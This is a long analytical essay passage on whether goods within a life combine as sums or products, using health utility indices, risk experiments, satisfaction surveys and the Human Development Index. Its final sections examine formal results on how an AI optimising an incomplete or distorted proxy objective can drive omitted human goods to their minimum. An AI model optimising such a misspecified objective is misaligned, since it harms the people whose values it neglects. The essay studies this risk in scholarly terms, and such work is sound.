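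A sum can't reproduce these scores. Noto and colleagues measured how much each single loss lowers the score, as a share of the gap between perfect health and the state with everything at its worst. If the scores were sums, the eight shares would add up to 1, but they add up to 4.50. The Canadian coefficients imply a total of about 3.6. *Development of the Incontinence Utility Index* reports the same pattern for five attributes of life with urinary problems, where the shares add up to about 2.1 in one group of respondents and 3.2 in another.

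Complements have a positive interaction constant, k, when the formula is fitted to goods. Noto and colleagues fitted it to losses and report a k of −0.998. It is negative because a second loss removes less value once the first has happened, which means that the goods are complements. Rewritten in terms of goods, the Canadian coefficients give a k of over 100 and the Japanese ones a k of several hundred. These values are less extreme than they look because k grows quickly with the number of goods. A k of over 100 is compatible here with keeping at least 41% of the value between the worst state and the best after any single loss.

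That 41% is the same Canadian cognition score that appears as 0.20 in the table, measured from a different zero point. A life with the worst cognition has a fifth of full value when measured from death, and about two-fifths when measured from the state with everything at its worst, which scores −0.36. People disagree about whether that state is worse than death. Of the 774 Japanese respondents whose answers went into the formula, 226 thought it was no better than death, while 548 thought death was worse. The Japanese formula scores the two almost equally, with the worst state at −0.002 and death at 0.

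### How well the formula fits

The developers tested their formula on people whose answers had not been used to build it. *Multiattribute and single-attribute utility functions for the health utilities index mark 3* (2002) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.88 between the formula's scores and directly measured scores for 73 health states, where 1 is perfect agreement. In Japan, the correlation for 53 states was 0.74. These are good results for a formula with so few components, but they concern average scores, and a multiplicative formula can fit a group's averages even when its members combine goods in many different ways.

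A single interaction constant also forces every pair of attributes to be complements. According to the Canadian formula, restoring a blind person's sight adds 0.53 if she can hear and only 0.33 if she is completely deaf. It seems at least as likely that sight matters more to someone who can't hear, because each sense can partly stand in for the other. The multilinear formula could allow for this, but it would need 255 constants for eight attributes.

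Another weakness is that many of the scores do not come directly from choices between gambles. Noto and colleagues took most of them from the thermometer and converted them with a curve fitted to three health states that people had judged both ways. The curve gives the mildest of the three a score of about 0.87 in both groups of respondents, but the gambles gave it 0.73 in one group and 0.69 in the other. Since the curve is this far off for a state used to fit it, it could distort the scores of other states too.

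A utility of 0.47 for deafness means that being deaf for life is exactly as good as a gamble with a 47% chance of perfect health and a 53% chance of death. It is hard to believe that many deaf people would take a gamble even slightly better than that. Most respondents were imagining the impairment, and the cards describing each health state marked the impaired attributes with symbols. Someone looking at a card with one marked line and seven unmarked ones may think about little except the marked one. That would make single losses seem worse than they are, and so make the attributes look like stronger complements than they are. Judgments about an otherwise perfect future with one thing missing may be distorted in the same way.

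### Money and years of life

Experimental economists have run versions of the coin-flip test to see whether people prefer the split coin, which is called correlation aversion, or the matched one, which is called correlation seeking.

Attema, l'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2019), in *Measuring Multivariate Risk Preferences in the Health Domain*, tested 98 participants at Erasmus University Rotterdam, who took part for course credit. Participants imagined that they had €240,000 and 40 more years to live. In a typical question about gains, one option offered an even chance of either €20,000 or nine extra years of life, and the other offered an even chance of both or neither. In the questions about losses, participants chose between an even chance of losing either some money or some years of life, so that they were certain to lose one of them, and an even chance of losing both or neither.

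| Money and years at stake | Chose the split coin |
|---|---|
| Gain €20,000, gain 9 years | 74% |
| Gain €44,000, gain 7 years | 76% |
| Gain €32,000, gain 5 years | 81% |
| Lose €30,000, lose 1 year | 30% |
| Lose €6,000, lose 3 years | 36% |
| Lose €18,000, lose 5 years | 32% |

Most people spread gains out but preferred to risk their losses together. Going by the majority of each person's answers, 79% were correlation averse for gains and 29% for losses. Of the 98 participants, 53 switched from averse for gains to seeking for losses, but a person's attitude to gains did not help predict their attitude to losses. Some of the variation between people is probably noise, since participants gave the same answer to a repeated question only 77% of the time.

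Attema and colleagues conclude that people treat money and longevity as substitutes for gains but not for losses. This is correct if "substitutes" refers to the scale derived from choices between gambles. It is less clear whether it also holds for how good the outcomes are, because a risk-averse person will choose the split coin even if the two goods simply add up. When only one good was at stake, 84% of participants were risk averse about gaining money and 91% about gaining years, and the risk-averse participants were more likely to choose the split coin.

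She may even choose the split coin if the goods multiply. Suppose she values her prospects by multiplying money (in thousands of euros) by years. In the first question, the matched coin gives 260 × 49 = 12,740 or 240 × 40 = 9,600, an average of 11,170. The split coin gives 10,400 or 11,760, an average of 11,080. The matched coin is better by less than 1%, because both goods are plentiful however either coin lands. If she is cautious enough to rank gambles by the average logarithm of this product, the two coins are equally good, and if she is any more cautious, she will choose the split coin.

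Correlation aversion is therefore weak evidence against the fragility claim. Cora, whose score for a future was −1 ÷ (enjoyment × novelty), also preferred the split coin, although her score falls without limit as either good runs out. A person can think two goods are both indispensable and still want to spread the risk when she has plenty of each.

The results for losses are closer to the cases that Yudkowsky described, which start from a good future and take something away. Participants preferred to risk both losses at once, as we would expect if they thought that the second loss mattered less after the first. An average taste for risk in losing money or years separately can't explain this preference, because participants were split almost evenly between risk aversion and risk seeking in those questions. But the preference reversed for gains, so people might treat enjoyment and novelty as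 substitutes if we asked about adding them to an empty universe instead of taking one away from a good future.

### Other pairs of goods

Attema and colleagues also summarise earlier research on length of life and chronic illness, which generally found correlation seeking. People typically prefer a gamble with even chances of a long life without pain or a short life with pain to one with even chances of a long life with pain or a short life without it. This makes sense if each extra year is worth less when it is painful, and it matches how health economists calculate the benefit of a treatment, by multiplying years of life by a quality score such as the Health Utilities Index. Studies of whether money is worth more to people when they are healthy or ill have had mixed results.

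*Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* reports experiments in which people chose between lotteries over income at different dates. They were correlation averse on average, and the study concludes that a sum over periods does not represent their preferences properly. Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, measured the same attitude without assuming that people maximise expected utility, so their method allowed for different reactions to positive and negative correlation. Participants were correlation averse on average in both cases.

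We shouldn't infer much from this about novelty or variety over time. Money is unusual because people can save it in a good year to make up for a bad one, which they can't do with friendship. Ordinary caution could also explain the preference, as in Abbas's example of two yearly payments.

Ebert and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Experiments on bivariate risk preferences*, paired a participant's wealth with waiting time in one experiment and with another person's wealth in a second. Fairness matters in the second experiment because both people win or both lose on the matched coin, while the split coin always leaves one better off than the other. Someone who dislikes inequality may therefore choose the matched coin whether or not her own goods are complements. The same motive could affect choices about whole futures, if people imagine the goods going to different groups.

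### Which independence conditions fail

Additive independence requires people to be indifferent between the two coins. If the Rotterdam participants had been indifferent and picked at random, about half would have chosen each coin. Instead, about three-quarters chose the split coin for gains and about two-thirds chose the matched coin for losses, so the condition failed in both directions. It also fails for income over time and for the attributes of health, where losing a single attribute lowers value several times more than a sum allows.

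Utility independence is a weaker requirement, but the Rotterdam results cast doubt on it too. If money and longevity are each utility independent of the other, the utility function must have the two-good form of Keeney's formula, in which k has the same sign at every level of the two goods. Someone with a positive k should therefore choose the matched coin in all six questions, and someone with a negative k should always choose the split coin. The 53 participants who switched did neither. A few of them may have answered inconsistently, but random error can't easily explain why participants chose the split coin in 76% of choices about gains and only 32% of choices about losses.

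One explanation is that money and longevity are complements below €240,000 and 40 years and substitutes above those levels. That would be a strange coincidence, since the experimenters chose those levels as the starting point, and the average participant could expect 15 to 20 years more than the 40. More probably, people judged each outcome as a change from the starting point they were given. If so, their choices don't come from a stable value function over outcomes, and it is unclear which set of choices we should use to decide how goods combine. An experiment could test which explanation is right by describing the same final outcomes to some people as gains and to others as losses.

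The Health Utilities Index also depends on utility independence, but its developers tested this mainly by checking the formula's predictions. Those predictions are good enough to support multiplying to get average health scores. They are much less useful for judging whether a given person's preferences satisfy utility independence, or whether it holds for goods other than health.

### Ordinary losses and goods that serve other goods

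The worst levels in these studies are still far from the complete absence of a good. *The Health Utilities Index (HUI®)* describes the lowest level of hearing as "Unable to hear at all" and the lowest level of speech as being unable to make oneself understood, or to speak. The lowest level for pain is severe pain that prevents most activities. People live with each of these and can still have close friends and a great deal to enjoy. A residual value of 0.47 for deafness applies to a world in which one person can't hear, and doesn't measure how much value would remain if nobody experienced anything.

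We can't find out by extending the scores downwards. In the Canadian formula, the first three steps down in cognition reduce the cognition factor from 1 to 0.83, and the last two reduce it to 0.42. If there were further levels, down to having no mental life at all, the factor might level off or keep falling to zero. The experiment on money and longevity is even further from an extreme, since every possible outcome gave participants at least about €200,000 and 30 more years of life.

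The goods in these studies are also valuable largely for what they make possible. After the interviews in Hamilton, 89% of respondents said that the effect on their ability to look after themselves had been quite or very important in their choices. Fewer said this about the effect on family life (76%), the happiness of others (69%), work (about 60%) and leisure (42%). The interviewers had told them to assume that their income, friends and family would stay the same, but many evidently still considered how an impairment would affect their lives with those people.

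This matters because means can be complements even when the values of the ends they serve add. Suppose someone cares only about reading and music, and the total value for her is the sum of the two. Reading needs both sight and clear thinking. Losing either would end her reading, so losing both would be no worse than losing one. Sight and clear thinking would therefore look like strong complements in any of these tests, even though the values of reading and music simply add. The complementarity in the Health Utilities Index could be partly or even mostly of this kind.

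A direct test of the fragility claim would have to offer people gambles on things they want for their own sake, such as friendship, knowledge and enjoyment, and include outcomes where one of these is missing altogether. It would also have to test gains and losses separately, and measure each person's attitude to risk using a single good. Participants could easily imagine a life without friendship, but a life without consciousness would be harder to imagine because, from the inside, it would be no different from death, which these studies assign a value of zero.

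## What surveys, spending and development indices show

Surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their health, their family and their life as a whole. The answers give a second kind of evidence about how goods combine within a life. Unlike most choices between gambles, they concern circumstances that people have lived through.

### Satisfaction with life and with its parts

Researchers usually predict overall satisfaction from a weighted sum of satisfaction with particular domains, such as work and leisure. For example, *The determinants of life satisfaction among Chilean workers* found that money, privacy, leisure, family life, health and work all contributed, with money and privacy contributing least. It also tried to control for personality, because a cheerful person may rate everything highly even if no domain affects any other.

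Rojas (2006), in *Life satisfaction and satisfaction in domains of life*, questioned whether life satisfaction should be modeled as a sum of satisfaction in separate domains. In the Mexican survey he used, life satisfaction had a modest association of 0.33 with the simple sum of seven domain ratings, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*. Rojas recommended the constant-elasticity family of functions instead, because it lets the effect of one domain depend on the levels of the others.

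In 2005, a larger survey in Catalonia asked secondary-school pupils aged 11 to 17 to rate their lives as a whole, and ten aspects of them, from 0 to 10. Analysts grouped the ten aspects into four dimensions and fitted three models to the answers of 4,670 pupils: a weighted sum, Rojas's formula, and a sum with extra terms for the square of each dimension and for each of the six pairs of dimensions. The third model fitted best, even after a penalty for its extra terms.

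But the interactions were few and small. Only one pair of dimensions showed clear complementarity. Satisfaction with health, living standards and achievements mattered more to pupils who were also satisfied with their knowledge and leisure. The standardised coefficient for this interaction was 0.05, compared with 0.31 and 0.27 for the two dimensions themselves, though interaction coefficients are hard to compare exactly with the others.

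These results also depended on how the analysts treated the top of the scale. Many pupils gave their lives a 10, and some might have gone higher if they could. Someone already at 10 can't report any benefit from a further improvement, so a ceiling can make goods look like substitutes. The analysts found a negative interaction when they ignored the ceiling, but it disappeared when they corrected for it. Rojas's formula did better than the weighted sum without the correction and worse with it. Rojas has argued that wellbeing may really have an upper limit, because the nervous system can respond to only so much stimulation. In that case, the correction would be a mistake.

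A more basic difficulty is that the ratings may only rank lives. Going from 4 to 5 may not be as big an improvement as going from 8 to 9. A ranking alone is usually not enough to tell a sum from a product, so a small interaction on the 0-to-10 scale is evidence of weak complementarity only if the steps are about equal in value.

### Choices between bundles of goods

Another approach is to ask people what they would choose. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, compiled a long list of aspects of wellbeing from psychology, philosophy and economics, then asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of bundles of these aspects. They used the choices to estimate relative marginal utilities, or how much a little more of one aspect is worth compared with a little more of another. The estimates were high for aspects related to family, health, security,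 values, freedom, happiness and life satisfaction.

This is closer than the Health Utilities Index to a test of goods that people want for their own sake. But marginal utilities describe small changes from where people are now, and for small changes almost any smooth rule is close to a weighted sum. Suppose three goods are all at 0.8, so that their average and geometric mean are both 0.8. Raising one good by 0.03 raises each measure by about 0.01. If one good instead falls to zero, the average drops to 0.53 and the geometric mean to zero. We can't tell from marginal utilities measured at 0.8 which rule is right.

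Comparing people in different circumstances would be more informative. If the rate at which people trade friendship for knowledge varied with their health, the three goods would fail the condition that justifies a sum. But the people who value friendship most may also have made sure they have plenty of it, which would look like complementarity.

### Is money worth less to people in poor health?

Economists have studied health and consumption in more detail than any other pair of goods, because how the two interact affects how much people should save and insure. They are complements if illness makes money less useful, for example because travel is less enjoyable for someone in pain. They are substitutes if illness makes money more useful, for example because a sick person can buy prepared meals and help around the house.

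In *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo followed older Americans and compared how much happiness richer and poorer people lost when they developed chronic diseases. They measured happiness by whether people said they had been happy for most of the past week. Richer people lost more, as we would expect if illness makes money less useful and so narrows the happiness gap between rich and poor. When the number of chronic diseases rose by one standard deviation, the value of additional consumption fell by 11%.

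Other studies disagree widely. The table gives the main estimates collected in *Approaches to Estimating the Health State Dependence of the Utility Function* (Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo, 2009).

| Evidence | Value of extra money in poor health, as a share of its value in good health |
|---|---|
| Payments that people with and without multiple sclerosis said would offset changes in their risk of having it | 8% |
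| Payments that chemical workers said they would want for exposure to new hazards | 77–93% |
| Happiness of older Americans after more chronic disease | 89% |
| Payments that consumers said they would want for risks from household chemicals | No clear difference |
| Saving and spending by retired Americans | 155% |

Some of the disagreement may be real. Brown, Goda and McGarry (2016), in *Heterogeneity in State-Dependent Utility*, found large differences between people that the usual background characteristics mostly didn't explain. People also valued money more if a disability stopped them working than if it required long-term care.

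But some of it comes from the formulas. Kools and Knoef (2019), in *Health and consumption preferences*, asked how much more income older Europeans need after their health declines to find it as easy as before to make ends meet. Their main estimate was 13.3%, and they concluded that money is worth more in poor health. In the model that they set out in their earlier working paper, *Health and the Marginal Utility of Consumption* (2017), illness multiplies the utility of consumption by a factor m, which is related to the income adjustment μ by

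m = μ^(γ − 1),

where γ measures aversion to financial risk. With μ at 1.133 and γ at 3, m is about 1.28, so an extra euro is worth 28% more to someone who is ill. With γ at ½, m is about 0.94, and the same survey answers imply that an extra euro is worth 6% less.

The sign changes because the formula's zero point makes the utility of consumption negative when γ is above 1 and positive when γ is below 1. Multiplying utility by more than 1 makes a person better off if it is positive but worse off if it is negative, in which case she needs extra income to compensate.

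In *Income Gradients in Health-State Dependence*, De Donder, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) used nearly 49,000 observations from the same European survey. They also found that people in poor health needed more income, on average 2% to 18% more depending on the measure of health. The increase needed was largest for poorer people and became negative at high incomes. They inferred that poor health makes money worth less to people on low incomes and more to those with the highest incomes.

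Their inference depends on the currency unit. They assume that the utility of consumption is its logarithm, which is positive only for amounts above 1, and they count in euros. Suppose someone who consumes €10,000 a year needs 10% more when ill. In their formula, illness then lowers the value of an extra euro by about 1%. If we count in millions of euros instead, the logarithm is negative and illness makes extra money about 2% more valuable to the same person. In the survey answers, before they apply this theory, income has a 9% to 17% stronger effect on people's ability to make ends meet when they are in poor health, which suggests that health and income are substitutes.

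The American happiness study avoids this problem by comparing changes across income levels, but it requires equal steps on the happiness scale to represent equal differences in happiness. Finkelstein and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of this kind could change sign under other plausible ways of converting happiness into utility.

Even if we accept the 11% figure, we can infer little from it about severe losses. It would result from an 11% fall in the health factor if utility were health multiplied by the benefit of consumption, but a sum with a small interaction term could produce it too. The two rules would differ greatly for someone with almost no health left. Money is also mostly a means to other goods.

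### Adding, averaging and multiplying in judgment

Psychologists have tested how people combine information more directly, by controlling what information they receive. From the 1960s, the American psychologist Norman Anderson asked people to rate, for instance, how likeable someone with two or more given traits would be. If the ratings are plotted against one trait, with a separate line for each level of another, the lines are parallel if people add the traits and fan out if they multiply them, because a difference in one trait then matters more when the other is high.

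Averaging also gives parallel lines, as long as every trait has a fixed weight. To distinguish averaging from adding, Anderson included mildly favourable traits in a description that already contained two very favourable ones. This raises the total but lowers the average, and people's ratings fell slightly, as averaging predicts. For other questions, people seemed to multiply. When Anderson and Clifford Butzin asked students to predict performance from ability and motivation, the lines fanned out, as expected if motivation is of little use to someone with no ability.

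Michael Birnbaum found in 1974 that a person's likeability isn't quite a simple average of their traits. A very bad trait reduced the effect of the others, so kindness or intelligence counted for less in someone described as dishonest. He found similar results when he asked people to compare differences in likeability, which makes it less likely that the rating scale caused the effect.

This pattern resembles complementarity, but it concerns how people form an overall impression, and they may give more weight to whatever is worst. Anderson's results also suggest caution about reactions to imagined futures. A reader who averages the features of a wonderful future will think less of it when the description adds a merely pleasant one, although nothing has been taken away. She will also probably react differently to a description that doesn't mention novelty than to one that says there isn't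 any.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme openly faced the choice between a sum and a product. Its Human Development Index scores countries on life expectancy, schooling and income, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three scores, ⅓(L + S + Y), and since then it has been their geometric mean, (L × S × Y)^⅓ (Anand, 2018, *Recasting Human Development Measures*).

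The Human Development Index switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean to make its three dimensions less substitutable, as *An Oddity in the Human Development Index* (Urzúa and Vilbert, 2024) explains. Under the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 in the income score made up for a loss of 0.1 in the life expectancy score in any country. The geometric mean penalises uneven scores, and penalises the same gaps more when the scores are low. Scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 have an arithmetic mean of 0.80 and a geometric mean of 0.78, a reduction of about 2%. For scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the reduction is about 9%, from 0.40 to 0.36. Critics soon complained that the change made Africa look worse than it should. In a reply reposted by PelicanWeb, the index's makers said that a method should be judged by its principles, not by whether people like the resulting scores. The critics' response, NYU DRI's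 *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), held the data constant and found that the new formula alone considerably lowered the scores of countries near the bottom, a disproportionate number of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) also objected to the principles. He pointed out that the new formula greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones and valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

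The first of these effects comes from multiplying the scores. Take a poor country with a life expectancy score of 0.5 and an income score of 0.1. If the life expectancy score falls to 0.4, raising the income score to 0.125 keeps the product the same, because 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4 × 0.125. In the old index, the income score would have had to double to 0.2. In a country where both scores are 0.9, the same fall of 0.1 in life expectancy would require a rise of about 0.11 in income, more than four times as much as in the poor country. The formula was meant to stop income from compensating for other things, but it let the smallest income gains make up for lost years of life where incomes are lowest. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* notes that the programme's reports had never explicitly discussed the price they put on a year of life.

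The same arithmetic applies to any formula that multiplies goods, including those proposed for the future. If value is enjoyment times novelty and novelty is at 0.01, raising it to 0.02 would make up for losing half of all enjoyment. Someone who thinks both goods are indispensable may still find that exchange absurd, and could set a threshold instead of multiplying them.

Ravallion preferred an older family of indices, devised by Satya Chakravarty, that apply diminishing returns to each score and then add up the results. Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that these indices have more sensible trade-offs than the official one but rank countries less sensibly. He traced each fault to a particular axiom and showed how to build an index with neither fault.

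Nobody in this dispute claims to have measured how longevity and schooling combine. Both sides start from judgments about which trade-offs or rankings are acceptable, then look for a formula that matches. The zero points are also choices, since the index assigns a score of 0 to a life expectancy of 20 years, even though a life of that length is not worthless. The geometric mean is therefore evidence that a public body found perfect substitution objectionable, and philosophers who share that judgment can cite it as agreement but not as data on how the goods combine.

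### Lives near zero

The surveys contain few people who lack a good entirely, and some of their rules exclude people who might lack one. The European study dropped respondents once they entered a nursing home. The Catalan analysis left out 199 pupils who gave the same answer to every question. This was a sensible precaution against careless answers, but it would also have removed any pupil who was completely dissatisfied with everything.

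A rating of zero doesn't mean that the good is absent, either. A pupil who is completely dissatisfied with her relationships may have a family and several friends, and one who gives her health a zero is well enough to be in school. Because the ratings record satisfaction, they also miss losses that don't bother people. A mind that couldn't get bored, for example, would give its life a 10 even after losing novelty.

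Everyone who answers a survey is conscious, so surveys can't measure how much other goods are worth without consciousness. Some respondents have more varied lives than others, but only within the human range. Even someone who has had the same job and friends for forty years has had far more variety than a mind that replays one experience forever.

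## How an optimiser turns an omitted term into a lost good

A world with no novelty or no consciousness would be so unlike anything people have lived through that something would have to bring it about. In Yudkowsky's essay, the cause is a powerful machine whose objective leaves that good out. But leaving a good out of an objective does not by itself remove it from the world. For example, a company that maximises profit has no term for birdsong in its objective, but birds may still sing outside its offices.

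### From a missing term to a missing good

Suppose a machine values goods A and B, people also value C, and all three draw on nine units of some resource, such as energy. Every unit that goes to C could have produced more A or B. If C depended on something the machine couldn't use for anything else, the machine would have no reason to interfere with C.

An omitted good that uses the shared resource can still survive if it helps to produce something in the objective. If discovery is √(r × n), where r and n are the resources spent on research and novelty, a machine that values only discovery will divide its budget equally between the two. C will disappear only if getting more A or B keeps requiring less C until none is left.

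The machine also has to optimise hard before the omitted good is lost. Let true value be the product a × b × c, and suppose that each good starts with one unit while six units lie idle. A machine that maximises a × b may well use the idle units first, which raises A and B to 4 each and true value from 1 to 16, so its early results would look very good. After that, it can raise its own score further only by taking the unit from C. Moving that unit to A and B raises the machine's score from 16 to 20.25 and reduces true value to zero.

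### The additive bound

If value is a sum of non-negative terms, leaving one out can do only limited damage. Write true value as V = W + v, where v is the term that the objective omits and W is the sum of all the others. Let x be the possible outcome with the highest V, and y the possible outcome with the highest W, which is the one the machine brings about. Since nothing beats y on W, W(x) − W(y) is at most zero. Therefore

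V(x) − V(y) = [W(x) − W(y)] + [v(x) − v(y)] ≤ v(x) − v(y).

If v is never negative, the loss is at most v(x), the amount that the omitted term contributed at the true optimum. For example, omitting a term that contributed a tenth of the best possible value loses at most a tenth of that value. The proof needs no assumptions about resources or trade-offs, and it holds however powerful the machine is.

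When the objective omits several terms, the loss is at most their combined contribution, by the same argument. As with the loss of a single good, at most one omission can therefore remove more than half of the value by itself.

This undermines one defence of the sum, which is that a mind without boredom might lose eight goods out of ten because discovery, adventure and new friendship would go along with novelty. If the mind's objective still has terms for those other goods, it will give them up only in exchange for at least as much value elsewhere in the objective. The omission can destroy eight goods' worth of value only if it removes the other terms too. That might happen if, for example, a taste for adventure comes from boredom, so that a mind built without boredom never acquires it.

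### Four ways to value nine units

The table shows four value functions applied to the nine-unit budget. Under all four, the best division is 3 units for each good. The machine maximises the same function with C's part left out, so it gives 4.5 units each to A and B and nothing to C.

| True value | Best division | Machine's division | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| √a + √b + √c | 5.20 | 4.24 | 82% |
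| a × b × c | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| ln a + ln b + ln c | 3.30 | No lower limit | None |
| ln(1 + a) + ln(1 + b) + ln(1 + c) | 4.16 | 3.41 | 82% |

Under the square-root sum, the loss is 0.95, well within the bound of 1.73. Under the simplest sum, a + b + c, the omission would cause no loss, because every way of dividing the nine units scores 9. Under the product, the omission loses all the value, because A and B are worth nothing without C.

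The sum of logarithms is separable and ranks positive levels as the product does. The inequality still holds for it, but ln c has no minimum, so v(x) − v(y) can be arbitrarily large. If C is a thousandth of a unit, the total is −3.9, and at a millionth of a unit it is −10.8. Adding 1 inside each logarithm gives every term a minimum of zero, and the loss becomes modest again.

A ruinous omission may come from a term without a floor, so it doesn't show that goods are complements. The axioms for gambles rule out a value of minus infinity, but they allow a very low floor, which can be nearly as bad. If a good adds 0.1 to a perfect future worth 1, and its absence counts as −1,000, the additive bound permits a loss a thousand times the value of the perfect future. This could matter for pain, which has no obvious limit, but it is harder to see why it would apply to novelty, which can't fall below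 zero.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, gave an early formal account of how leaving a good out of an objective leads to its loss. Their model describes the world by several attributes, each with a minimum value, and human utility rises with each of them. Raising any attribute tightens a shared resource constraint, which leaves less room to raise the others. A robot receives a proxy objective that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest, and it changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

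Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proof assumes only that attributes compete for resources and that optimisation is complete. It assumes nothing about how goods combine, so we can't infer from it how bad the final state is. They remark that the state "may not even be suboptimal".

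The main theorem gives a condition under which losses are unlimited. For every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u, ignoring the floors, must be compact. This means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If the condition holds, then for every incomplete proxy and every u, however low, maximising the proxy is certain to bring utility down to u or less once the floor on an omitted attribute is low enough. The converse also holds.

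This loss does not require complementarity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that their condition can hold when utility and the resource constraint are both additively separable, as long as the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. Overall utility then falls because the omitted attributes can keep falling while increases in the others add less and less.

In their own example, a website's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Utility is the plain sum of the four levels, and the squares of the levels can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality, the system raises each of those to about 7.1 and sets the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. A website that started above 14.1 ends up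 worse off. But the loss from the optimum is 5.9, within the additive bound of 10, because levels below zero would also use up resources, so the system gains nothing by pushing the omitted goods that low.

### Does the theorem explain ordinary failures?

An example from the philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) shows that the loss depends on how far the omitted good can fall. True value is x + y, where x and y are two goods that cannot fall below zero, and the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each good, for a total of 6.64. A machine that maximises x alone drives y to zero and reaches a total of 4.25, almost two-thirds of the best total. If y could fall to −10, the total would be about −5.7, and if it could fall to −100, the total would be about −96.

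Neth objects that the theorem doesn't show that maximising a proxy will make things worse. With the floor at zero, a world that starts with 2 of each good (4 in total) finishes slightly better off, at 4.25, while one that starts with 3 of each finishes worse off. The theorem covers neither case, because it applies only when some floor is low enough.

The compactness condition also excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Neth replaces x + y with 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks all states the same way but always lies between 0 and 1. The theorem no longer applies, even though the machine goes to the same corner as before and people regret it just as much.

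Neth proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance requires that every best possible state has some omitted good above its floor. If it holds, maximising the proxy never achieves the best outcome. Actual Balance, which is stronger, requires that some omitted good is above its floor today and that every possible state with that good at its floor is worse than today's world. If it holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves the world worse than it is now.

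These conditions are easier to believe than compactness, partly because they don't need a precise scale of value, but without such a scale they can't measure the damage. The square-root sum in the nine-unit example satisfies Minimal Balance, and it satisfies Actual Balance whenever the world starts with a value above 4.24, yet the machine still preserves 82% of the best possible value. Neth explains well why maximising a proxy can be worse than doing nothing, but the fragility claim also needs a reason to think that almost nothing of value would be left.

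Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider how to prevent the loss. If the robot must hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. If people can also keep updating the proxy to include both the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources and those that matter least, then, given some further assumptions, the process converges to the best possible state. Neth replies that people use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about, and that this remedy requires them to measure all of it.

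### Ruin with nothing left out

An objective can also include every good but combine them wrongly. Cross and colleagues prove results about such objectives and about objectives that match human values in almost every possible state of the world.

In the general definition, an optimiser takes a target value function, an initial probability for each state and a level of optimising power k, and returns new probabilities. At k = 0 the probabilities stay the same. As k rises, the expected value of the target never falls, and as k grows without limit, the probability concentrates on states where the target is close to its highest value. One such optimiser multiplies the initial probability of each state by e^(kg), where g is the target's value in that state, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A target is catastrophic if every optimiser, whatever the initial probabilities, eventually brings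 expected human value down to its lowest possible level.

In their first model the world has finitely many states, with values from 0 to 1, and developers can guarantee only that the machine values most of them correctly. If people consider no state perfect, a single error can be catastrophic, because the machine may give the worst state a score of 1. The paper's example is a railway junction with four settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. The machine assigns the same values to the first three but gives the fourth a 1. If all four settings are equally likely at first, expected human value is 0.5. With the optimiser just described, it falls to 0.26 at k = 10 and to 0.006 at k = 50.

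People who regard some states as perfect are safer. If they assign at least three different values to states, a machine can cause a catastrophe only if it is wrong about the value of every perfect state and at least one other state.

The second model has a continuous range of states, and developers test the machine on a random sample of them. They can make the tolerated error and the chance of exceeding it as small as they like, provided neither is zero. Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic target always passes. They build one by adding a narrow spike of height 1 at a state that people consider the worst. If the spike covers a millionth of the states, a thousand random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing it.

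Additivity gives no protection here, because the machine's scores for rare states can be wrong by any amount. If its scores were never off by more than α in any state, maximising them could lose at most 2α of value, by much the same reasoning as the additive bound.

The third model returns to attributes. The machine values more of everything people care about, but it may trade one attribute for another at the wrong rate. It then ends up on the frontier, where raising one attribute means lowering another. When the range of possible states is bounded, some proxy brings human value down to a level η or below exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less. In the paper's restaurant example, one such proxy gives weight to both meals served and customer satisfaction but still sacrifices satisfaction completely. Reaching the worst possible state requires an oddly shaped range of options,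 which Cross and colleagues call "possible, but not terribly natural".

When value is a sum, distorting the weights can do far more damage than omitting a good. Suppose nine units of resource are divided among 100 goods, and value is the sum of the square roots of their levels. The maximum is 30. A machine that ignores one good achieves 29.85, a loss of half a per cent. Putting everything into a single good is also on the frontier, but achieves only 3, a loss of 90%. Only an extreme distortion causes a loss that large. A machine that gives one good ten times its proper weight, and weights the other 99 correctly, puts about half of the resource into that good and still achieves 77% of the maximum.

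### How likely is a ruinous proxy?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers every incomplete proxy of the kind they consider, but it requires low floors. Cross and colleagues don't require them, but they prove only that ruinous proxies exist, not how often training would produce one. They acknowledge this and expect the most natural proxies that pass a demanding test to serve people well.

An estimate would require a probability for each value function that training might produce. There is some evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, and a spike at exactly the worst state looks like an extra complication. But Cross and colleagues point out that simplicity depends on the language used to describe the function, and that the choice of language can make any particular function as probable or improbable as one likes.

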